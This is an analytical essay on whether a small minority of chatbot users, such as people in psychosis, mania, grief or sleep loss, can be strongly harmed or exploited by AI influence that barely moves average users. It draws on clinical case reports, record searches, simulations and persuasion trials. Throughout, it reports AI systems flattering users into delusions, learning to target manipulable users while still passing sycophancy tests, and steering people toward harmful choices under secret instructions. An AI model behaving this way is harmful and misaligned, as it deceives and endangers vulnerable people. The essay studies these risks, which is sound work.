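# Susceptible minorities among AI users as targets of manipulation

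## The claim and its five premises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when the estimate appeared in October 2025, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

That figure does not measure how many people a chatbot has harmed or even influenced. Many of the people counted may have been just as ill without it, and OpenAI warned that the estimate might change substantially as its methods improve. Still, a share of users too small to notice in most experiments can amount to as many people as live in a large city.

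Researchers on AI persuasion mostly ask how far a system moves the average person. A different worry is the susceptible minority, the small share of users who respond to an influence far more strongly than average. If such people exist and a chatbot reaches them, a system with almost no effect on most of its users could still seriously harm those people or lead them to harm others. This matters for threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the harm requires. To account for the susceptible minority, a threat model has to consider what a single person, or ten, might do or suffer, as well as the effects of average influence on elections and public opinion.

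### How many people use the main chatbots

ChatGPT's weekly user count has grown by half since OpenAI made its estimate. It was more than 1.2 billion in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists OpenAI's earlier figures of 800 million in October 2025, over 900 million in February 2026 and over a billion at the end of August. The same 0.07% of 1.2 billion would be 840,000 people, though the rate dates from October 2025 and may no longer hold.

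The other large services count differently. In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. According to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Meta said in autumn 2025 that more than a billion people a month used its assistant, Meta AI, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, had over 100 million monthly users in April 2026. TVN24 points out that monthly counts cannot be compared with ChatGPT's weekly one, because a monthly count includes people who use a service once and leave. Mediasat reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed about 40 million customers in November 2026 without separating individuals from businesses. One business may have thousands of people using the system. The services' figures also cannot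 be added together, because many people use more than one service.

### Persuasion, manipulation and intent

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in someone's judgement or hides what the influencer is doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction: persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often works covertly and avoids that scrutiny. Other researchers don't separate the two. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on risks from advanced models, counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a model scores the same whether it used good arguments or manipulation.

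Authors also disagree over whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort existing definitions by four features: an incentive to influence, intent, covertness and harm. Among the definitions they review, Susser and colleagues' requires the manipulator to act both intentionally and covertly. Baron requires only that the manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about the means, not that they be aware of any intent to manipulate. Kenton and colleagues, writing about language agents, leave intent out and consider whether the influence benefited the system, whether it bypassed the person's rational deliberation, and what state it left the person in.

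It is also unclear what intent would mean for a machine. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about a machine's mind, but they concede that nobody agrees on how to test for such intent.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, and it starts telling lonely users that their friends don't understand them, because lonely users rate such replies highly. Nobody planned this. The chatbot's behavior is manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition only if the chatbot itself can have intentions, but it may well be manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition even if it can't. The lonely user is just as badly off under either definition, so the dispute matters less to a threat model than to law or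 ethics.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a flattering reply needn't conceal anything or serve any plan. Most people probably find it mildly irritating, but agreement alone may be enough to reinforce a user's delusion or to persuade someone with doubts about a bad plan to go ahead with it.

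Susceptibility is how strongly a given person, in a given state and situation, responds to a given influence. A vulnerability is a condition, such as illness, isolation or crisis, that may raise susceptibility or may only make the consequences worse. OpenAI's 0.07% estimate at best measures vulnerability. It does not measure how many of those 560,000 people a chatbot could sway more easily than others.

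### The argument

The argument has no canonical statement. The version below is a reconstruction, put together from claims that different authors make separately.

1. People respond very unevenly to influence from AI systems.
2. Measures of the average effect, the mean change across everyone exposed, do not show this.
3. At deployment scale, when hundreds of millions of people use one system, the strongly responsive few are many people.
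4. An influence can reach them without anyone knowing in advance who they are.
5. Some serious harms need only a few people.

Therefore threat models should count the susceptible few as well as the average user.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), a conceptual paper, discusses the unevenness in premise 1 and names age, mental health and passing mental states among the things that make some audiences easier to persuade or manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), comes closest to arguing for premise 2. It found that models which had learned to manipulate often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI asserts a mild form of premise 3 when it says that a growing user base means some conversations will involve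 people in distress. Premise 4 also comes from Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to pick out manipulable users even when they made up only 2% of a simulated population. Premise 5 comes from security analysts, including RAND, the American policy research organisation.

Premise 2 has less support than it appears to, because Williams and colleagues tested what a model does, while the premise is about what happens to people. A simple calculation gives it some support, though. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and compares people who talked to a model with people who only read information cards. If paid online volunteers resemble ChatGPT's users, about seven of those participants would have a trait with a frequency of 0.07%. Even if all seven moved from one end of a 100-point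 scale to the other, the average of the whole group would change by 0.07 of a point, which is too little to notice.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 together amount to a multiplication. Let *N* be the number of users, *s* the share of them who are highly susceptible, *r* the share of those whom the influence reaches, and *e* the chance that a person it reaches goes on to do or suffer the harm in question, over and above what would have happened anyway. The expected number of cases is

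*N* × *s* × *r* × *e*.

The calculation about ChatGPT includes only *N* and *s*, and it uses a proxy for *s*. The other values here are invented for illustration. If a tenth of the 560,000 people were reached and one in a hundred of those reached were affected, the result would be 560 people. If only one in 100,000 of those reached were affected, the expected number would be about half a person, so probably nobody would be affected. A very large *N* can make up for a very small *s*, but not for every other factor being very small at once. Much of the disagreement over the claim is about *r* and *e*, for which there are no published user counts.

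The premises can also fail separately, with different results. If people responded more or less alike, it would be enough to know the average response. If only premise 4 is false, anyone who wants to influence susceptible people must first find them one at a time, with some effort, as human recruiters do. If premise 5 fails, the susceptible few are still a concern for clinicians and consumer protection, but security planners can mostly disregard them.

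The conclusion is deliberately limited to the claim that the few should count "as well as" the average. The five premises don't show that strong influence over a few matters more than weak influence over everyone, though some may want to claim this. Supporting that claim would require a numerical comparison of the two harms.

### Mass persuasion and the irresistible machine

Readers may confuse the claim with two other pictures, the more familiar of which is mass persuasion of a public. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes AI models shifting public attitudes on critical topics at large scale, undermining informed decisions and deepening polarisation. In its experiments, a "voter", who may be a person or another language model, gives an opinion after several rounds of conversation. The researchers compare this with the voter's initial opinion and the one the model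 was pushing. The average effect is the right measure of mass persuasion because only the total matters. A shift of one percentage point among 50 million voters is 500,000 votes, regardless of whose votes they are.

The possible size of that effect has long been disputed. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, found that most measured effects of earlier propaganda were only one or two percentage points of vote share, and that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Chatbots have since been more persuasive than that record would suggest. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study by Salvi and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 was as persuasive as human opponents in debates, and more persuasive when it had personal information about the person it was debating.

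The other picture is of an AI that can talk anyone into anything. *Risks from AI persuasion* offers a usable test for this. Someone from a modern industrial society is warned that they are about to talk to an AI that can fake images and may be lying, and then talks to it for as long as they like. The system is "highly competent" at persuasion if there is roughly a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it above their other sources of information for at least the next few days. The essay gives a 15% chance that such a system arrives at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, though it calls its numbers "very made-up". One reason it gives for doubt is that people who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly against rivals during human evolution, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to find.

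The susceptible-minority claim requires far less than a 50% chance of manipulating a user. One in a thousand is enough, since that share of ChatGPT's weekly users is 1.2 million people. The claim also doesn't require an AI with unusual abilities, so it could be true of chatbots already in use. The evolutionary argument for doubt is weaker here too, because natural selection can make most people hard to fool and still leave exceptions. The essay allows for such exceptions, speculating that the sense of whom to trust may be easy to disturb and that this may be part of how cults work.

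The claim is hard to refute because it requires only a susceptible minority. A person who holds it can explain away any disappointing experiment by supposing that the responsive group is even rarer and that the researchers missed it. A null average effect therefore doesn't refute premise 1, but it doesn't support it either. Support has to come from evidence of strong responders.

### Harm to users, harm through users, and exploitation

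The claim comes in three versions, and evidence for one carries over only in part to the others.

The simplest is that the harm falls on the susceptible users themselves. Someone in a crisis gets worse, or gives up on friends and obligations for the sake of a chatbot. Nobody has to intend this, and sycophancy may be enough to cause it. Premise 5 is then true almost by definition, because this harm can occur with only one susceptible user. Causation is hard to establish because people in distress seek out someone to talk to, and a chatbot they used while getting worse may have contributed to the decline, slowed it, or had no effect.

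Harming other people through susceptible users requires much more, because the user must come to believe something dangerous, decide to act on it, and be able to. *Risks from AI persuasion* observes that implanting a chosen belief seems much harder than producing one of the delusions that brain damage causes by itself. That counts against this version of the claim, because if it is right, a chatbot will more easily intensify a belief the user already has than implant a new one, and the resulting harm to others would be erratic and undirected.

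In deliberate exploitation, the manipulator may be a person, such as a fraudster or a recruiter, or a misaligned system, meaning an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Hidden aims do seem to work on people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* summarises an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a secret objective raised the odds that participants would choose the worse option five- to eightfold, while participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This result is about participants in general and does not show whether a susceptible few responded more than the rest.

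It is also unclear how much an exploiter gains by tailoring the approach to the person. According to the same survey, Matz and colleagues found that personalised messages from language models outperform generic ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts found that political microtargeting adds little. An exploiter may not need to tailor anything, since he can send everyone the same message and focus on the few who reply.

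## What makes a user susceptible

If premise 1 is right, something must make some people respond to a chatbot more than others do. The cause could be a lasting trait, such as a habit of jumping to conclusions, or a passing state, such as grief, mania or several sleepless nights. It could also be the person's situation, if they talk to a chatbot for hours a day, see few other people, and use a model that remembers their past conversations.

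Whether susceptibility comes from a lasting trait, a temporary state or a situation affects both how many people are at risk and what anyone could do about it. A questionnaire could in principle identify people with the trait. If 0.1% of users are in a risky state at any moment and the state lasts two weeks, as many as 2.6% could pass through it in a year, and most of them would have seemed ordinary when they signed up. Situations depend partly on the product, so a developer can change them.

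*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) suggests several traits that may make a user susceptible. People with psychosis, who lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations, tend to form overconfident beliefs from very little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, which leaves them fewer chances to check an odd idea with another person. Most of this is inferred from older research on these conditions rather than from observing people using chatbots.

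Case reports describe temporary states that can make a user susceptible. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. A chatbot might also help bring on a risky state. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) applies the diathesis-stress model, in which illness develops when stress acts on an existing predisposition. Because a chatbot is available all night, a predisposed user can lose sleep and spend less time with other people. However, the review found only seven articles on psychosis and chatbots, six of them conceptual.

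The effects of a user's situation are hard to separate from those of illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. His time online grew from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings alone with a chatbot. The isolation may have made him more susceptible, but withdrawal is also a common symptom of psychosis, and he was already withdrawn before the chatbot took up his evenings.

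### The circularity problem

Explaining a chatbot's influence on a user by calling him susceptible is circular if "susceptible" only means that he was influenced. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for a month and comes to believe that he has a secret mission, while a million others talk to it and don't. The word could be applied afterwards to whichever users were influenced, so it can't predict who will be.

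Researchers can fix this by measuring the predictor beforehand. They would give people a questionnaire on, say, unusual beliefs or recent sleep, and later check whether high scorers had changed more than low scorers under the same influence. They would also need a comparison group without the chatbot. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 high scorers get worse over a year with a chatbot, against one in 1,000 low scorers. If 20 in 1,000 high scorers also get worse without a chatbot, then high scorers are likely to fall ill anyway, and the chatbot has made no difference to them.

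States such as sleep loss need to be measured more than once, because a person who slept well in January may be sleeping badly in March. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) recommends following young users over time and measuring often enough to detect changes in each person's risk. It also notes that a small proportion of users credit an AI companion with preventing a suicide attempt. The people who respond strongly to chatbots, if they exist, may therefore include some whom chatbots help.

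*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. It measured psychosis risk with a screening questionnaire unrelated to AI, so being classed as high-risk did not depend on reporting effects from a chatbot. Of the 846 respondents who had used generative AI, 241 scored above the cutoff. High-risk respondents were no more likely than others to have tried it, but 22% of high-risk users used it several times a day, compared with 10% of low-risk users. They were also more likely to see it as a therapist (46.5% against 22%) and to agree that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions (a quarter against 6%).

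Those differences are large, but Buck and Maheux asked everything at the same time, so the results don't show whether people take paranoid thoughts to a chatbot, the chatbot feeds the thoughts, or both. The two sets of questions also overlap somewhat, since someone who generally suspects hidden control will probably suspect it of AI too. And about 28% of the sample scored above the cutoff, which is too many for that group to be the susceptible minority itself. If one user in 1,000 developed a serious delusion through a chatbot, and all of them were high scorers, only about one high scorer in 280 would be affected. The questionnaire might help researchers narrow their search, but it can't identify the particular users a chatbot will harm.

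### How a conversation could amplify a belief

Dohnány and colleagues propose a mechanism they call bidirectional belief amplification. It starts with a fragile idea, such as a user wondering whether her coworkers left her out of lunch on purpose, while adding that she may be overthinking it. A sycophantic model affirms the worry and elaborates on it, perhaps by listing other signs of exclusion to look for. She now has what looks like a second opinion, along with details she hadn't thought of, so she comes back more certain. The model generates its next reply from text that includes her new message, and that reply goes further in agreeing with her. If the product stores memories, the process can resume the next day where it stopped.

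A user is susceptible only if she gives weight to agreement and the model keeps adapting to her. A friend might also agree at first, but he would eventually get bored, disagree or call someone for help.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations about the lunch, each ten turns long. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, using one of six personas that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A separate copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The more paranoid a chatbot message was, the more paranoid the user's next message tended to be (a coefficient of 0.37). The user's effect on the chatbot was slightly larger (0.45).

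This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, one of which was sometimes instructed to reinforce paranoia. Real people may not behave like GPT-4o-mini playing a person. The researchers accept that the simulation can reveal little about human thinking, and they call much of their account speculative.

The title of Dohnány and colleagues' paper refers to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison. In the classical description, someone with a real psychosis passes a delusion to a close companion who isn't psychotic. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and its user may be more seriously ill than the companion in the classical cases. This is a fair objection to the name, but Dohnány and colleagues say they make no strong claim about what a chatbot believes, and the loop they describe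 works just as well if it believes nothing.

### Unlucky users

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user without the weakness that the amplification account seems to depend on. This user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

The user wants to know whether something is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe, and begins 50% confident that it is. In each round she states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says "safe" seven times in ten. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and otherwise away from it. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives the claim that best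 supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The share of sycophantic replies is called π. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything in particular.

At first the user believes that the chatbot is impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies her odds by

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

in one direction or the other. Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic" spiral when she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. From even odds this takes 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is only about 86. With an impartial chatbot this hardly ever happens. The standard formula for a random walk puts the chance at no more than (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

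Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π, the share of replies that were sycophantic. Even at 10%, significantly more users spiralled than with the impartial chatbot, and at 100%, half of them did. The paper cites measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put the rate of sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70%. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often at every level. Falsehood alone therefore doesn't account for the result, because sycophantic errors build on the user's last message and random ones don't.

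They then tried two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot to invent anything. This helped but didn't solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two facts will support it in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes much the same error, in which the user treats examples picked to fit her own hypothesis as new evidence about the world.

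The second remedy was to warn the user, who then judges from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot is and discounts what it tells her. Far fewer users spiralled, but the rate stayed significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for π from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell from π = 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to detect. Moderate flattery is worse for her because she keeps learning from a source that is partly reliable. With both remedies together, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 upwards. A truthful flatterer misled the warned user more often than a lying one, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

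These users are identical in their starting belief and reasoning ability, yet some finish nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the falsehood. The difference comes from which facts came up and which opinion they happened to voice early on, so interviewing the deluded users would reveal no trait that set them apart. Some real victims may likewise be unlucky rather than unusual. Premise 1 would then be right that only some users end up deluded but wrong that those users were more susceptible to begin with, and no questionnaire could identify them in advance. Making the chatbot less sycophantic would still protect them.

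It is doubtful how far this applies to severe delusions, because the model's user starts out giving the falsehood a 50% chance. That is plausible for a worry about vaccines, but hardly anyone gives even odds to the idea that the universe is fake, which a man in the paper's opening example came to believe. A user who starts at 1% needs 23 net replies in favour of the falsehood instead of 12. She would also voice the idea in only about one round in a hundred, so a sycophantic chatbot would spend nearly all its time agreeing with her sensible view. Chandra and colleagues confirm that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals. Luck may decide what happens to people who already half believe something, but traits and states have a lot to do with who half believes it in the first place. However, real people bring up a preoccupation far more often than their degree of belief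 in it would suggest, and the model leaves this out.

The simulated user also has no source of information except the chatbot, so the model is about isolation as much as sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues treat her as an upper limit on how robust real people could be, since no human reasons better. But a worse reasoner whose sister tells him he's wrong may well do better than an ideal reasoner who has only the chatbot to consult.

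### What the clinical records show

Psychiatrists have so far studied real patients through single cases and searches of medical records. "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how patients use language models, warns that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that outsiders do not know what most of the people in press reports were suffering from.

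The most detailed case comes from San Francisco. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She was taking medication for depression and a prescription stimulant for attention deficit disorder. After a 36-hour stretch on call with little sleep, she began asking GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT at first warned her that it could never replace him. She continued the conversation through another sleepless night, and it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions went away with treatment.

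Her case combines trait, state and situation. She described a lifelong tendency to "magical thinking", she was bereaved and exhausted, and she had spent the night talking to a chatbot. Understanding how language models work didn't protect her, much as the warning didn't fully protect the Bayesian user.

Three months later she relapsed. ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by then, and she found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She had again lost sleep, this time because of air travel, and had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. The relapse suggests that her state mattered more than the chatbot's replies, at least the second time. The logs from the first episode suggest the opposite, because the delusion grew during the conversation, and a single case is not enough to settle the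 question.

Record searches cover many more people in much less depth. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, or about 0.07%, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, mostly through delusions, though there were also cases of suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. OpenAI's figure for weekly users matches this percentage by coincidence, since it measures signs of illness in conversations rather than harm that staff noticed. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks the true number is much higher because the search could find only what staff had written down. He also says the study doesn't show a direct causal link. Some patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms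 or feel less lonely.

A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 73 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients. The comparison groups were 17 people who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

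The 28 harmed patients did not differ significantly from the others in past hospital stays, medication, outpatient treatment or suicide attempts. But 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues conclude that patients may be particularly vulnerable in the early phase of psychotic illness, which would make susceptibility more a temporary state than a lasting trait.

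That reading is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out a role for traits. Everyone in it had a psychotic disorder, so a predisposition shared by all three groups would not show up as a difference between them. The groups are also so small that only large differences would be statistically significant. Of the harmed patients, 57% had been in a psychiatric hospital before, against 82% of the neutral users, and even this gap wasn't significant. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's life when they see a first episode, and so hear about the chatbot more often.

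The study offers little evidence that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. These records would not include healthy people who become convinced of something strange but never see a psychiatrist, and the Bayesian model describes those people best.

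### Coppock's objection

The strongest evidence against premise 1 comes from politics. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock examines many randomised survey experiments in which some participants receive a persuasive message and others don't. He finds that supporters and opponents of a policy both move a little towards the message, and by similar amounts. The same holds when he divides people in other ways. Groups that disagreed beforehand therefore stay about as far apart afterwards.

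If people generally change their views by similar amounts in response to a message, as Coppock's finding suggests, there may be no significant susceptible minority. A chatbot with a weak average effect would then also have a weak effect on the old, the lonely and the credulous. The finding also explains why the idea of a gullible few is tempting. Someone with an extreme belief may have started close to it and moved no further than anyone else, but we assume that a message moved him a long way. The burden of proof is on those who claim that some users are unusually susceptible, because Coppock has experiments with control groups, whereas the evidence for unusual responders consists mostly of case reports, simulations and records.

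These experiments, however, test something quite different. Participants typically read or watch a short message about a policy once, then answer some questions. They come from general samples, which contain very few people who are in a first episode of psychosis or on their third night without sleep. Coppock compares the average responses of large groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, and these averages can be the same even if a few people in each group respond far more strongly. Delusions also seem to take longer to develop than a single short message allows. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article on testing chatbots for mental health risks, says that clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks.

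The Bayesian model shows how both could be right: Coppock's result would hold for a single message but not for repeated exchanges. After one reply, every simulated user has moved from 50% to either 60% or 40%, so an experimenter who stopped there would find small effects of the same size in everybody. After 100 rounds with a sycophantic chatbot, many of the same users are nearly certain, on opposite sides.

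Equal responses can also have very unequal consequences. Suppose a conversation makes everyone slightly more suspicious, by the same amount. Most people won't notice, but someone who was already about to confront a neighbour may now do it. That person is vulnerable without being more susceptible than anyone else. A threat model would therefore have to include people who are near a threshold for action as well as people who are easy to persuade.

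The reply shows only that Coppock's finding doesn't rule out people who respond unusually strongly to long exchanges. Anyone who claims that a single chatbot message can transform a rare kind of person still has to account for Coppock's experiments.

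## Why average effects can miss strong effects on a few

To test whether a chatbot persuades people, researchers usually divide volunteers at random into two groups. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for something, and the control group chats about a neutral topic. Everyone rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compare the average change in each group. The average change can be close to zero even when a few people have changed their minds completely.

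Suppose 0.1% of people shift by 50 points and the rest don't shift at all. The mean shift is

0.001 × 50 = 0.05 points.

If 0.1% of users each moved 50 points on a 100-point scale and the rest didn't move, the mean would shift by only 0.05 points. It would shift by the same amount if every user moved 0.05 points, which would hardly matter. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is 1.2 million people.

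No realistic trial would detect an average effect that small, because people's answers vary a lot anyway. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's beliefs changed after they talked to a chatbot with no hidden aim. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 22 points. At that spread, a trial would need about three million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 points. The strong responders wouldn't be noticeable in the spread either, since adding them would raise the standard deviation only from 22 to 22.06.

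### How large a trial would have to be

A trial may not include any strong responders. If one person in 1,000 responds strongly, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none. Usually only half the participants talk to the persuasive chatbot, and the chance that none of those 500 is a strong responder is 61%. If one of them is, the researchers see a single rating that jumped by 50 points, and they can't tell whether the chatbot convinced that person or the person moved the slider carelessly.

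Counting cases works better than averaging, but it still takes a very large trial. Suppose some serious outcome happens to 1 in 1,000 people in the control group and 2 in 1,000 of those who use the chatbot. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are those two rates, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. On average, a trial of that size would have about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. With 1,000 people in each group, there would be about one case and two cases, a difference that often occurs by chance. Even *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* had only 10,101 participants, far fewer than 47,000.

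A trial that finds no cases can still miss a rare effect. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A trial of 1,000 people with no cases is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, which would be 3.6 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. A trial would need 300,000 people and no cases to rule out a rate above one in 100,000.

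The rule also assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people in question and that researchers checked them for the outcome. The main persuasion trials meet neither condition, because they recruit volunteers and measure opinions or small choices.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved them about 13 points further than a control chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, who had researched the issues and stood to win up to £1,000, and 4.7 for randomly chosen laypeople. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.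 The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

Those are all averages, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether they held across 49 overlapping subgroups of participants, defined by demographics, politics and psychology. The AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of them. That is good evidence that its advantage is widespread, but each subgroup's figure is also an average and can also miss strong effects on a few people. The paper's main text doesn't show how individual changes were distributed. Its closest measure is the share of people who began opposed to a proposal and ended up supporting it, which was 48% among those who talked to the AI and 24% to 34% among those who talked to humans.

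The same paper looks much more closely for unusually persuasive people than for unusually persuadable ones. It estimates a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, in case the averages hid a few exceptional ones, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's. This was possible because the typical persuader talked to many people. Most listeners had far fewer conversations, but many came back for several sessions on different issues, so the data may be enough to show whether the same people changed their views a lot each time. That would be a direct but rough test of premise 1.

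In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants to rate the policies again. Among the 2,782 who did, typically after ten months, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That average would be the same whether everyone kept about a seventh of the original change or one person in seven kept all of it and the rest kept none. The average does limit how many people could have responded strongly. If nobody had moved away from the AI's position, at most 3.8% of people could have kept a shift of 50 points, because 0.038 × 50 = 1.9. But 3.8% of ChatGPT's weekly users would be about 46 million people, so a very large number of strong responders would still fit within this limit.

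Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied manipulation rather than open argument. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful option, for instance, was a cheap tracker whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some assistants had secret instructions to push a particular harmful option.

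In the financial situations, participants moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with a manipulative assistant and 28.3% with a neutral one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Also giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics did not significantly change these rates. An effect this common is plainly not confined to a rare minority, but the purchases and quarrels were imaginary and participants had nothing to lose.

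Sabour and colleagues give more detail about individual differences than a single average would. They report the share of decisions that got better, got worse or stayed the same, and they tested whether personal traits predicted the outcome. Lower self-esteem was associated with worse financial choices, and a stronger sense of social obligation was associated with better emotional choices. But they tested 27 factors in two sets of situations, and about three of those 54 tests would be expected to reach significance by chance. Only these two did, so the experiment doesn't reliably identify any type of person as susceptible.

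The experiment also excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, because it might have distressed them. That was the right decision, but it means the results don't cover people in a psychiatric crisis, the group premise 1 is mainly about. Only 154 participants talked to a manipulative assistant, so even if none of them had reacted extremely, the true rate among healthy people could still be as high as about 2%.

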